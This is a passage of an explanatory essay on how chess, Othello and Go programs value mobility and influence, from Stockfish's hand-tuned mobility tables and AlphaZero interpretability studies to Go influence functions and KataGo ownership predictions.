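Turing's laundry objection applies to the first stage, because a program that imitates grandmasters will give mobility some weight even where it was only a by-product of their moves. The second stage is a better test because it rewards winning. But evolution changed all the weights together, so we cannot tell from the program's strength how much of it came from mobility in the middlegame or the endgame.

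### Stockfish's mobility table

Stockfish had the most thoroughly tested mobility weights. Since 2013, volunteers have lent its developers computer time to play a changed version against the old one, often for tens of thousands of games. To tune many numbers at once, the developers shift each one randomly up or down, play that version against one with the opposite shifts, and move every number slightly towards its value in the winning version. After many repetitions, the random effects largely cancel out.

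The last hand-written evaluation had a table for each type of piece, with one column for the middlegame and another for the endgame. As pieces left the board, the program gradually moved from the first column to the second. Here are some of the entries for a bishop, converted into pawns:

| Squares counted | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
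| 3 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| 6 | +0.42 | +0.27 |
| 8 | +0.49 | +0.31 |
| 10 | +0.62 | +0.38 |
| 13 | +0.76 | +0.47 |

In the middlegame, a bishop's first three squares add 0.60 pawns and its last three only 0.14. Keyano's weights for Othello flattened out in the same way. Suppose White has one bishop that can reach a single square and another that can reach ten, and can open two more squares for either. Opening them for the first bishop gains 0.39 pawns, compared with 0.10 for the second. Shannon's formula would value both improvements at 0.2 pawns. His guess was good on average, though, since the bishop's whole range is 1.13 pawns over 13 squares, or 0.09 pawns per square, close to his 0.1.

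Material still counted for far more than mobility. The bishop itself was worth about 6.5 pawns in the middlegame, so even a completely trapped one kept most of its value. Gerd Isenberg wrote in Wilson's discussion thread in 2020 that material still dominated evaluation in strong programs, although king safety and advanced pawns could outweigh several pawns.

As the game went on, the importance of mobility changed differently for different pieces. The difference between the best and worst bishop shrank from 1.13 pawns in the middlegame to 0.75 in the endgame, mainly because Stockfish valued pawns more highly in the endgame. For a rook, it grew from about 1.0 to 1.2 pawns. One likely reason is that rooks need open lines, which are more common once pawns have left the board. A programmer called lucasart listed weights with a similar pattern in Muller's thread, *Mobility eval*. They doubled for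 rooks and queens in the endgame but stayed the same for knights and bishops.

### Which squares to count

Stockfish left every square that an enemy pawn attacked out of its mobility count. For example, a white knight on c3 attacks eight squares, including b5 and d5. If Black has a pawn on c6, that pawn can capture a knight on either square, so Stockfish counted only the other six. Counting all eight would reward White for two moves that usually lose a knight for a pawn.

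It also left out squares occupied by the player's own king or queen, by pawns that were blocked or had hardly advanced, and by pieces shielding the king. Bishops were treated as if they could move through a queen on the same diagonal, because the queen could easily move away. A piece pinned to its king counted only squares along the line of the pin. The result was an estimate of where the piece could usefully go, rather than a count of its legal moves or the squares it attacked.

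After trying many rules, lucasart found that every condition based on pieces other than pawns made the program worse. Muller, who had suggested leaving out squares guarded by any less valuable enemy piece, gave one possible reason. A rook that attacks a square guarded by a knight cannot safely go there, but it still keeps the enemy queen out. Pawns also tend to stay in place longer than pieces, so the squares they guard are likely to remain unavailable.

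Don Dailey, who wrote the program Komodo, also excluded empty squares attacked by enemy pawns when counting mobility, and used a table in which having some mobility mattered more than having a lot. Some of his earlier programs had measured "range", the moves a piece would have if only pawns were on the board. Under this measure, a knight on f3 doesn't lower the score of a bishop on g2, since the knight will probably move.

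However, Mincho Georgiev tested several schemes and got the best results from counting all squares, not just safe ones, with a single bonus for the total. He warned that this might depend on the other weights in the program. Muller had found that forward moves were typically worth twice as much as sideways or backward ones. Another programmer in the thread pointed out that too large a bonus for forward moves would encourage a piece to retreat, because it would then have more squares in front of it.

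### What the term is worth

Programmers have measured how much mobility helps by adding it to a program and playing games. Dean (2023), in *What's mobility worth in your engine?*, reports a gain of about 30 rating points in games between versions of the program Blunder. Erik Madsen reports a gain of 62 points for MadChess against ten other programs, and Kurt Peters a gain of under 30 for KhepriChess. If these informal reports are right, a program that adds mobility would score about 54% against a previously equal opponent with a gain of 30 points, and 59% with a gain of 62.

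The estimate of "about a ply" is even less certain. King was recalling an estimate that Jonathan Schaeffer had supposedly made, and wondered whether it still held for programs that searched nine or ten plies. The 2023 ratings do not settle this, because the value of an extra ply depends on how deeply a program already searches.

Small differences between ways of counting are much harder to measure. Dailey said that Komodo's developers had to settle for 50,000 fast games for most tests, which still leaves a margin of error of roughly two or three rating points. He added that results at fast speeds do not always hold at slower ones. The time spent on counting also matters, as it did for Iago. Counting was particularly slow in Peters's program because it was written in JavaScript.

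### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

Suppose a program counts all the squares a bishop can move to and, separately, the safe ones, and that the two counts always rise and fall by the same amount. Weights of 0.10 and 0, 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.15 and −0.05 would then lead to the same moves, and tuning could stop at any of them. Someone who looked only at the second weight could conclude that safe squares are worthless, valuable or harmful.

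KnightCap had both counts, and many chess programs have less obvious overlaps. Lucasart thought Stockfish's separate space term was largely redundant with mobility, which fits Slater's correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space. In the thread *Mobility Evaluation ?*, the programmer Evert noted that a king's mobility can be part of king safety and a pawn's mobility part of pawn structure. A low weight for mobility may therefore mean only that other terms already include most of it.

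Mobility also overlaps with material. If a programmer adds 0.2 pawns to every entry in Stockfish's bishop mobility table and subtracts 0.2 pawns from the value of a bishop, every evaluation stays the same. Only the differences between entries therefore have meaning, not their signs, and the value of average mobility can be included in either the table or the bishop's material value.

Removing a term shows how much it adds to the remaining terms. If mobility and space contain much the same information, removing either may weaken play only a little, while removing both weakens it a lot. A fair test would also retune the other weights after each removal to compensate. Logistello could do without its mobility terms because its patterns already held much the same information.

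Samuel (1967) wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the rules he wanted to test were not independent, so he could not change one and hold the others constant, and a definitive set of experiments was virtually impossible. He also gave up the assumption that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. His newer program looked up groups of features together in tables, so mobility could be worth more in some positions than in others.

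### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish 12 added a small neural network alongside its hand-written evaluation in 2020. Hugging Face's copy of *evaluate.cpp*, a file from Stockfish's code, contains both. At first, Stockfish used the network in most positions and the hand-written evaluation when one side was far ahead in material.

The inputs to Stockfish's first neural network recorded where the pieces stood in relation to each king, and none of them counted moves. Mobility could still influence the network, because the developers trained the early networks on scores from searches that used the hand-written evaluation, which included mobility. Stockfish 12, which introduced the network, was much stronger than the version before it. In 2024 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether.

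In 2026 Stockfish is still the leading chess program, and its developers continue to test changes in huge numbers of games, but they no longer have a mobility table to tune. Any value the program gives to mobility is spread across the weights of a neural network, and researchers can find it only by testing how the network responds to different positions.

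## What self-taught chess networks value

Stockfish's first networks learned from scores that already included mobility, so it would be no surprise if they valued it. AlphaZero is a better test because its developer, DeepMind, gave it only the rules of chess, and it learned everything else by playing against itself. If it values mobility, that must be because mobility helped it predict who would win.

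### The match with Stockfish

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018) that AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Its score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero had to rely much more on judging each position well.

The version of Stockfish in that match still had a hand-written evaluation. When its developers added a neural network in 2020, the program immediately gained about 80 rating points, according to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023). Other programmers used DeepMind's published method to build Leela Chess Zero, which was still competing at the highest level in 2023.

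For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for every move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Monte Carlo tree search uses these values instead of playing random games to the end, as the original version of the search did. Before the match, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. The training procedure kept moving the network's values towards the results of these games and did not directly reward mobility.

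### How AlphaZero plays

Sadler, a grandmaster, and Regan, a Woman International Master, describe AlphaZero's style in *Game Changer* (2019), drawing on thousands of its games, many unpublished at the time. In their account, AlphaZero keeps its own pieces active and confines the opponent's, especially the king. It also gives up material for advantages that may take dozens of moves to produce results.

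Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, gave them a possible reason. Traditional programs apply a mobility term in much the same way in every position, so programmers have to keep its weight low to avoid doing harm where mobility matters little. A neural network can learn where mobility matters and give it more weight there.

Some of AlphaZero's style may come from its search instead. Stockfish gives a position the score of its best line, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has searched. In one position from the match, after a very short search, AlphaZero's estimated score was 87% for its best-rated move but only 66% overall, because most of the search had gone into other moves. Averaging favours positions with several good moves over positions with only one, so it rewards flexibility. The effect should fade as the search concentrates on the best moves.

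### A pawn for a confined king

Sadler and Regan's "Endgame class" is a game in which AlphaZero, playing Black, gave up a pawn to restrict Stockfish. After White's 31st move, material was level. Each side had two rooks and six pawns, and White had a bishop and a knight against Black's two bishops. Sadler considered Black's far-advanced pawn on a3 one of Black's strongest assets.

AlphaZero let White take the a3 pawn. It played 31...c5, which drove White's knight from the centre to c2, where the knight attacked the pawn. While the knight took another move to capture it, AlphaZero pushed its g-pawn from g7 to g3 in three moves. From g3 the pawn guarded f2 and h2, two of the squares White's king needed to get out of the corner. On move 46 a bishop check from c4 closed the remaining exit through f1 and e2. The king went back to g1, and its only legal move from there was to h1.

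AlphaZero won its pawn back on move 50 and exchanged a pair of rooks, which removed one of White's few active pieces. White's knight then settled on f6, deep in Black's half and too far away to help stop Black's last c-pawn. The game ended on move 57, when White could no longer prevent that pawn from becoming a queen.

The sacrifice looks different if we count legal moves. The table shows how many each side would have if it were that side's turn. The last column gives the score from White's point of view, using only the material and mobility terms of Shannon's formula.

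| Position | White's moves | Black's moves | White's extra pawns | Shannon's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 31...c5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| After 34...g3 | 24 | 21 | 1 | +1.3 |
| After 47.Kg1 | 24 | 37 | 1 | −0.3 |

Just after the sacrifice, AlphaZero was behind in both material and mobility. It later took the lead in mobility, entirely because its own pieces gained moves. White had about as many moves as before, but fewer of them were useful. The rooks and the knight could still move around, while the king could not come out to help them. A count of legal moves does not measure this loss of flexibility.

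In another game, AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight and shut Stockfish's queen in a corner, where the queen had only two legal moves and either one would have lost it. Stockfish still had plenty of moves with other pieces, but its strongest piece was out of play.

These games show that AlphaZero could win in this way, but not how often it did, because Sadler and Regan chose them to illustrate themes. A sacrifice usually brings several benefits at once. In "Endgame class", for example, giving up the a-pawn also opened a file for Black's rooks.

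### When the network learned to value mobility

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, measured how closely the network's values followed human ideas at different points in its training. They used six scores from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and "imbalance", which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces. They calculated these scores for 100,000 positions from human games and fitted the formula

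v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b).

Here c₁ to c₆ are the six scores, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights w₁ to w₆ are comparable, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that brought v̂ as close as possible, on average, to the network's value v, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during training.

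Suppose mobility has a weight of 0.2 and the other terms add up to zero. A player whose mobility score is one standard deviation above level then gets a value of tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, which corresponds to an expected score of 60%. If the other terms add up to 2, the same mobility raises the value only from 0.96 to 0.98, because the player is already winning.

Training lasted a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each. Material began to count after about 16,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats followed at about 32,000, although elsewhere McGrath and colleagues say that mobility came in gradually between 10,000 and 30,000. Space appeared late and kept a fairly low weight, and imbalance had almost no effect.

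The networks that Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved for Othello also learned to play for mobility relatively late, possibly because extra moves help only a player who can pick out the good ones. In AlphaZero's earliest games both sides moved almost at random, so more moves would have helped little, while a player with an extra queen could still win by accident.

AlphaZero played both sides of its self-play games, so a difference in skill cannot explain why positions with more mobility led to more wins. In Slater's statistics, the players with more available moves may simply have been better players. The formula also accounts for material, king safety and threats at the same time, whereas Slater at most controlled for material.

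AlphaZero does not simply maximise its number of legal moves, even though mobility has a positive weight. In a version of the network trained by Tomašev and colleagues, 1.d4 was the most probable first move, at 38%, while the cautious moves 1.e3, 1.d3, 1.c3 and 1.h3 together got 13%. Yet if White could move again immediately, it would have 30 legal moves after 1.e3 and only 28 after 1.d4.

### What the measurement cannot show

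The formula shows that the network's values tend to rise with Stockfish's mobility score, but the network may not be calculating mobility and using it. It could be responding to something that usually accompanies mobility, such as open lines towards the enemy king.

McGrath and colleagues also tested whether a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer of the network could predict a human concept, a method called probing. Many concepts became much easier to predict at around 32,000 training steps, about when mobility began to affect the values. But probing has the same weakness, because a sum that predicts mobility may be tracking something correlated with it. Even a correct prediction shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move.

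One can hardly change mobility on a chessboard while holding everything else constant. Giving a bishop more squares requires moving the bishop or whatever blocks it, which usually also changes the threats or the safety of a king.

The choice of concepts also limits the results. Stockfish's mobility score counts only squares that its programmers considered useful, so if AlphaZero's evaluation depends on mobility to different squares, the formula will miss part of that dependence. The formula also adds up the six scores separately, so it cannot represent the selective use of mobility that Lai described, where mobility matters a lot in one kind of position and little in another.

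Space may matter more than its low weight suggests. It overlaps so much with mobility that mobility's weight may account for most of the effect of both.

McGrath and colleagues used the same human games throughout so that any change in the weights had to come from the network, not from the positions. But AlphaZero may reach different kinds of positions in its own games, and the weights could be different there.

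McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any human concepts in advance. One pattern in the third layer appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The network therefore seems to compute something close to mobility in its early layers, perhaps to judge exchanges of pieces. Many patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

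### Stockfish's network and its old evaluation

Stockfish 14.1 contained both a learned evaluation and a hand-written one, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two. They took 100,000 positions from Leela Chess Zero's data and measured how much each concept in the hand-written evaluation helped explain the scores from each evaluation.

They used Shapley values, which deal with overlap between concepts by averaging how much each one adds to every combination of the others. Suppose mobility and space are the only concepts. If mobility alone explains 5% of the variation in the scores, but adds only 1% once space is included, its Shapley value is the average, 3% or 0.03.

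| Concept | Hand-written evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Mobility seems to count for about a third less in the network's scores than in the hand-written evaluation, partly because the old concepts as a whole explain less of the network's scores. The values of all the concepts add up to 1 for the hand-written evaluation and about 0.75 for the network. As a share of that total, mobility fell only from 3.5% to 3.1%, while king safety fell from 8.6% to 2.5%. These shares are rough, because the total of 0.75 does not match another result Pálsson and Björnsson report, that a weighted sum of the same concepts explains less than half of the variation in the network's scores.

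Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better. Despite its low figure for king safety, the network was often more accurate about attacks on the king. It had apparently learned another way to evaluate them, and the same could be true of mobility.

Small Shapley values are also partly a result of the sample. If one side is a rook ahead in many of the positions, material will explain most of the variation in any sensible evaluation. But a strong program usually has to choose between moves that leave material equal, and mobility could still decide that choice.

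### Concepts without a human name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people may not have. For a given position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had rejected. They then searched for a weighted sum of the network's activations, using as few activations as possible, that was higher at every step of the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the sum had to be lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains the method in detail.

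Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To test a candidate's usefulness, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this version found AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the rest because they fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

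Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied example positions with AlphaZero's solutions. All four got better at finding its moves in other positions that illustrated the same concepts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that at least some of the concepts are real ideas that people can learn.

In one example, most players would capture on h5 and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. This is hard to describe as maximising mobility or any other single quantity. According to Schut and colleagues, the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

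Schut and colleagues also strengthened a concept's pattern of activations in AlphaZero and found that its moves then fitted the concept better. This is evidence of cause and effect, which probing cannot provide. One could test mobility in a similar way by strengthening the pattern that best predicts Stockfish's mobility score, leaving the patterns for material and king safety alone, and checking whether the network's value estimate rises and whether AlphaZero gives up more material for active pieces. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can push a network into states that never occur in normal play, where its output may make no sense.

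### Changing how pawns move

Another way to test the value of mobility is to change the rules. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants, each with one small change. They then estimated what the pieces were worth from 10,000 games of each, using a formula like McGrath's but with differences in the number of pieces as its inputs and the result of the game as its target. The table gives some of these values in pawns:

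| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Pawns can never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |

When pawns gained mobility, every other piece became worth fewer pawns. Relative to a knight, a pawn was worth 36% more when it could always move two squares, and 69% more when it could move sideways. The pieces, the board and the aim of the game stayed the same, so this shows that mobility makes a piece more valuable much more strongly than a correlation would.

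The extra moves helped in other ways besides giving players more choice. Pawns that can always move two squares reach the far side sooner, and in 29% of the games a pawn became a queen or another piece with such a move. Sideways moves bring a pawn no closer to promotion, yet they raised its value even more. They let players repair weak pawn formations and made up 11% of all moves in that variant.

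Taking mobility away had much less effect. Pawns that could never move two squares were worth about as much as ordinary pawns, perhaps because a pawn can make that move only once. Small differences in the table may be noise. For example, the rook's value fell from 5.63 to 4.76 when stalemate became a win, although neither rooks nor pawns moved differently.

The stalemate variant is relevant to Slater's argument that mobility is itself the criterion for winning. This is only partly true in ordinary chess, because stalemate is a draw, but in the variant, leaving the opponent without a legal move always wins. If the chance to take away the opponent's last move were a major reason to value mobility, AlphaZero should have played the variant quite differently from ordinary chess.

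When stalemate counted as a win, the share of draws in games played at a minute per move fell only from 97.9% to 97.1%. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who studied the games, found little change in the opening or the middlegame. The new rule mainly affected certain endgames, and the defender could almost always hold a draw without relying on stalemate. For most of a chess game, mobility seems valuable because of what the pieces can do with it, and hardly at all because the opponent might run out of moves.

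## Go: influence against territory

Counting legal moves helps somewhat in chess and a great deal in Othello, but it is almost useless in Go because, as Beal pointed out, both players nearly always have the same moves. The mobility term in Shannon's formula would therefore stay close to zero for the whole game, no matter who was winning.

Go players judge whose territory the empty points are likely to become. Much of opening strategy is trading secure territory for influence or the reverse, and self-taught programs have changed how much of one professionals will give up for the other.

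### A corner for a wall

The invasion at the 3-3 point is a simple example. Go coordinates use letters for columns, starting from the left and skipping I, and numbers for rows, starting from the bottom. White has a stone on D4 and Black invades the corner at C3. White blocks at D3, Black extends to C4, White plays C5, Black B5, and White C6. In the old textbook sequence, Black continues at D2, White stops the advance at E2, Black connects at C2, and White protects the wall with F3.

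Black now has a safe corner with about nine points of territory, and the next move. White has no territory yet, but has a wall of six stones from C6 to F3 that faces the centre and both neighbouring sides. Go players call a wall thick if it has no serious weaknesses, and call its strength thickness. If White adds stones further out, the wall may become part of a framework, or moyo, a large area that one player has loosely outlined. A framework can become territory, but the opponent still has room to invade it.

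According to Lin's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (2017), players before AlphaGo would have ridiculed this invasion in the opening because they thought the wall was worth far more than the corner.

Teachers usually advise players to use a wall for attack rather than to surround points. If White fences off the area in front of the wall, Black can play elsewhere or reduce the area from outside, and White has used many stones to make a modest territory. If White drives a weak black group towards the wall, Black must use moves to save it, while White's attacking moves can surround territory on the far side of the group. The benefit of a wall may therefore appear far from the wall, which makes influence hard to calculate.

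### Spreading numbers over the board

Early programmers tried to calculate influence from the distance to nearby stones. Bouzy's *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go* describes a method that Zobrist published in 1969. Each black stone starts with a value of 64, each white stone with −64, and each empty point with 0. In each of four rounds, every positive point adds 1 to each of its neighbours and every negative point subtracts 1.

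Suppose there are black stones on F10 and J10, with two empty points between them, and no other stones nearby. After three rounds the values are as follows, with the lines below the stones mirroring those above:

| Line | C | D | E | F | G | H | J | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
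| 11 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 6 | stone | 7 | 7 | stone | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The values in the table give a reasonable picture of influence, since they are highest between the stones and fade with distance. Zobrist also tried to find territory by counting every point above some threshold, which Bouzy thought inadequate. In the table, a threshold of 7 would pick out only the two points between the stones. But if the two stones stood side by side, the four points directly above and below them would also reach 7, although the stones would enclose nothing.

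Bouzy's solution was to follow the spreading, called dilation, with several erosions. In an erosion, each point's value falls by 1 for every neighbour that is at zero or belongs to the other colour, but never drops below zero. The outermost values shrink first. After seven erosions, G10 and H10 still have 7 and every other empty point in the table has 0. The same seven erosions reduce every empty point around two adjacent stones to 0.

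A single stone in the open should not create any territory. To ensure this, Bouzy set the number of erosions to

e = d(d − 1) + 1,

where d is the number of dilations. Three dilations therefore need 7 erosions, four need 13 and five need 21. More dilations let the program recognise larger territories.

GNU Go, a free Go program, used five dilations and 21 erosions to find territory, five dilations and 10 erosions to find frameworks, and four dilations and no erosions to find a wider "area". It therefore distinguished territory from influence by applying more erosions.

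Bouzy considered the method robust and said that it recognised territory almost correctly in all positions. He cited the tournament results of his program, Indigo, as evidence of the method's practical value. Indigo finished 10th of 17, 13th of 16, 5th of 6 and 10th of 14, which is weak evidence for the method, though other parts of the program could also have caused the poor results.

According to GNU Go's manual, the method's main defect was that programmers could not tune it. It also treated all stones of one colour alike, though a stone that the opponent is about to capture has little influence. GNU Go's later influence function therefore ran only after the program had judged which stones were tactically stable. Its programmers also added imaginary enemy stones at likely invasion points, such as 3-3, so that the program would not count an open corner as territory.

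Players objected that such maps were too smooth. In the forum thread *influence concensus map*, one of them pointed out that moving a stone by one line can greatly change how much it controls, while a function of distance changes only slightly. Another thread, *Influence in go* (2012), notes that decades after Zobrist, programmers still had not agreed on how to calculate influence.

Monte Carlo programs can estimate ownership without a formula for how influence fades with distance. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, did this by playing many simulated games to the end and counting how often each player ended up with each point. The estimates are only as good as the play in those games.

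### AlphaGo and the centre

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned first from human games and then from games against itself (DeepMind, 2026), beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, diagonally above an enemy stone on the fourth. Professionals thought such moves were bad because the opponent can extend along the fourth line and take a lot of territory underneath. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports that the estimated chance of a human professional playing the move was one in ten thousand, but that professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months.

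Plaat quotes commentary that calls AlphaGo's talent for controlling the centre "second to none". But the commentary also reports that AlphaGo had not been considering the move a few moves earlier, so the move was not part of a long-prepared plan to build influence.

AlphaGo sometimes favoured influence and sometimes gave it to its opponent. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) contrasts two of its games. In one, White held three corners while AlphaGo had little secure territory but influence across the whole board. AlphaGo made an exchange that was certain to strengthen White's position in return for greater potential. In the other, AlphaGo crawled along the second line with six stones, gaining only about four points and giving White a strong wall. According to a Go proverb, there is "only defeat" on the second line. But the crawl kept White's stones apart, and AlphaGo then wore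 down White's influence from both ends and took a winning lead.

AlphaGo also revived the early 3-3 invasion by leaving out its last four moves. After White's stone at C6, Black plays elsewhere. This leaves the corner a little less secure, but Black can still finish the sequence later or escape along the left side.

*The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), from the strategy blog resigning in sente, explains why omitting the old exchange matters. White's wall has a weakness at D5, where Black could cut it. The exchange lets White play F3, which makes the cut less dangerous and the lower side harder for Black to enter. Without the exchange, Black can still live in the corner if White attacks, so Black has no need to strengthen White's wall. White's quiet extension to C6 now leaves Black free to play elsewhere and gives White only moderate influence, so it has largely disappeared from high-level play.

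White now often chooses among sharper replies. In one, White keeps the corner, while Black, the invader, gets the next move and a strong shape on the outside, which provides influence instead of territory.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any human games. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalls that during 40 days of training the program found many of the corner sequences that people play, then replaced some with new variations. Players had therefore been partly right, and their traditional sequences were not just habits that AlphaGo had copied from human games.

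### How professional openings changed

A year after AlphaGo made the 3-3 invasion respectable, the best professionals were playing it even on the third move, according to the American Go Association. They included Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a corner sequence as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where the fighting began. The previously most popular sequences quickly became rare after February 2017, when the first strong program became publicly available. The most popular new sequence had hardly ever appeared before and soon made up 18.7% of the total. Professionals' play also became more alike, as the combined share of the four most common sequences rose from 8–13% before 2017 to as much as 37% afterwards.

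Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found a much smaller effect. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. One reason for the difference is that Beheim looked mainly at the first two moves. Professionals still start at the same few points but now play differently in the corners afterwards.

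Interest in the centre had also risen and fallen long before AlphaGo. In 1933 Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen started a style called shinfuseki, which stressed speed and the centre. Rapley (2025) argues from game records in *Shinfuseki* that the style's history was more complicated than the usual story of a revolution. Beheim found that nearly all of shinfuseki's experimental openings had died out by the 1990s, though Takemiya Masaki had by then made large central frameworks popular again.

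Professionals have copied programs mainly in the opening. *PGD* (2022), a paper on a large collection of professional games, reports that agreement with the moves programs choose rose sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves, but much less later in the game. Professional judgement as a whole may have changed less than the openings. *Matilda* (2026) tested how much a program's search helps to predict professional moves. The search improved predictions by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

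### Do programs value influence less?

Many players concluded from the 3-3 invasion that programs prefer territory. In the forum thread *Has AI taught us anything new recently?*, one player writes that programs take territory quickly and then drastically reduce the opponent's large frameworks. On this view, people used to overrate influence because they were not good enough at invading.

Another explanation is that programs value influence but give low ratings to many of the walls that people used to build. In *Who says AI is territorial?*, a player shows a position in which KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, gives up 20 points of solid territory for a vague framework and lets the opponent move next. John Fairbairn replies that KataGo always evaluates the whole board, never a corner sequence by itself, so the same wall may be good in one game and poor in the next.

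The thread *Fun with sanrensei* gives KataGo's estimates for such a case. Black has stones at three star points along one side, an opening that aims for a large framework. White has a stone near one of Black's corners, and Black must choose on which side to block White in that corner. The textbook choice builds a wall that works with Black's framework, and KataGo then estimates that Black has a 40.0% chance of winning and is 3 points behind. If Black blocks on the other side, which separates White's outside stone from the corner, the estimates are 42.8% and 2.0 points behind. The thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* explains that "2.0 points behind" means Black would need two more points for a fair game.

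Both choices give Black a wall, so KataGo's ranking of them has little to do with whether influence is worth having. It rates the wall that isolates an enemy stone above the one that enlarges a framework, which fits the old advice to use walls for attack. A single position proves little, though, and the two moves differed by less than 1% in the evaluation of another program, Leela Zero.

The shortened 3-3 invasion is better evidence for the second explanation. If programs assigned little value to influence, they would be less likely to avoid strengthening White's wall. Instead they leave out an exchange that makes Black's corner more secure, largely because it would strengthen the wall. AlphaGo's play in the "Magic Sword", a complicated family of corner sequences, also supports this explanation. AlphaGo, as White, lets Black build an impressive wall and then approaches it. The wall looks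 thick but is not, and Baker and Fan explain that it may become a target if Black does not reinforce it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a program that is good at reducing frameworks will give most walls a lower value. One could test how much each contributes by having KataGo evaluate the same corner exchange on many boards. If programs value influence less in general, the side with the wall should do worse than professionals used to expect on nearly every board. If the quality of the wall matters more, the results should depend heavily on whether the wall has weaknesses and whether there is anything nearby to attack.

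### Influence as a probability

KataGo's neural network predicts the winner, the final score and the owner of every point. For each point it gives a number o between −1 and 1, where 1 means the player to move will certainly own the point and −1 means the opponent certainly will. If one player must end up with the point, the chance that the player to move will own it is (1 + o)/2, so a value of 0.25 means a chance of 62.5%.

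*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) added ownership and score predictions to speed up training. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one region, the final ownership shows which region it was, while the result alone does not. Without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

Ownership values put territory and influence on the same scale. KataGo usually counts a point for the player who occupies or surrounds it, so the expected lead is the sum of the values over the board, before adding the compensation White gets for moving second. Suppose Black is certain to own 14 points in a corner, while a white wall faces 56 empty points, each with a value of 0.25 for White. The wall is worth 56 × 0.25 = 14 points, the same as the corner, so the expected lead before compensation is zero if the rest of the board is even.

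However, the two sides' chances of winning may not be equal, because they also depend on whether the 56 points are independent, which the ownership values don't show. If the points are independent, White's total will usually be within about seven points of the average, and White wins roughly half the time. If a single invasion decides who gets all 56, White wins by 42 points with a probability of 62.5% and otherwise loses by 70.

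Influence and territory therefore still differ in how certain their points are. A secure corner is worth nearly the same number of points however the game continues, while a framework's value is an average over a wide range of results. How much uncertainty a player wants depends on the rest of the board, and a player who is ahead usually wants less.

The values also do not show which stones are responsible for them. A wall on the left may raise White's chances on the right by making a black group there harder to save. One way to measure a stone's influence is to add or remove it and see how the ownership predictions change across the board. Unlike in Zobrist's method, influence measured this way does not have to fade smoothly with distance.

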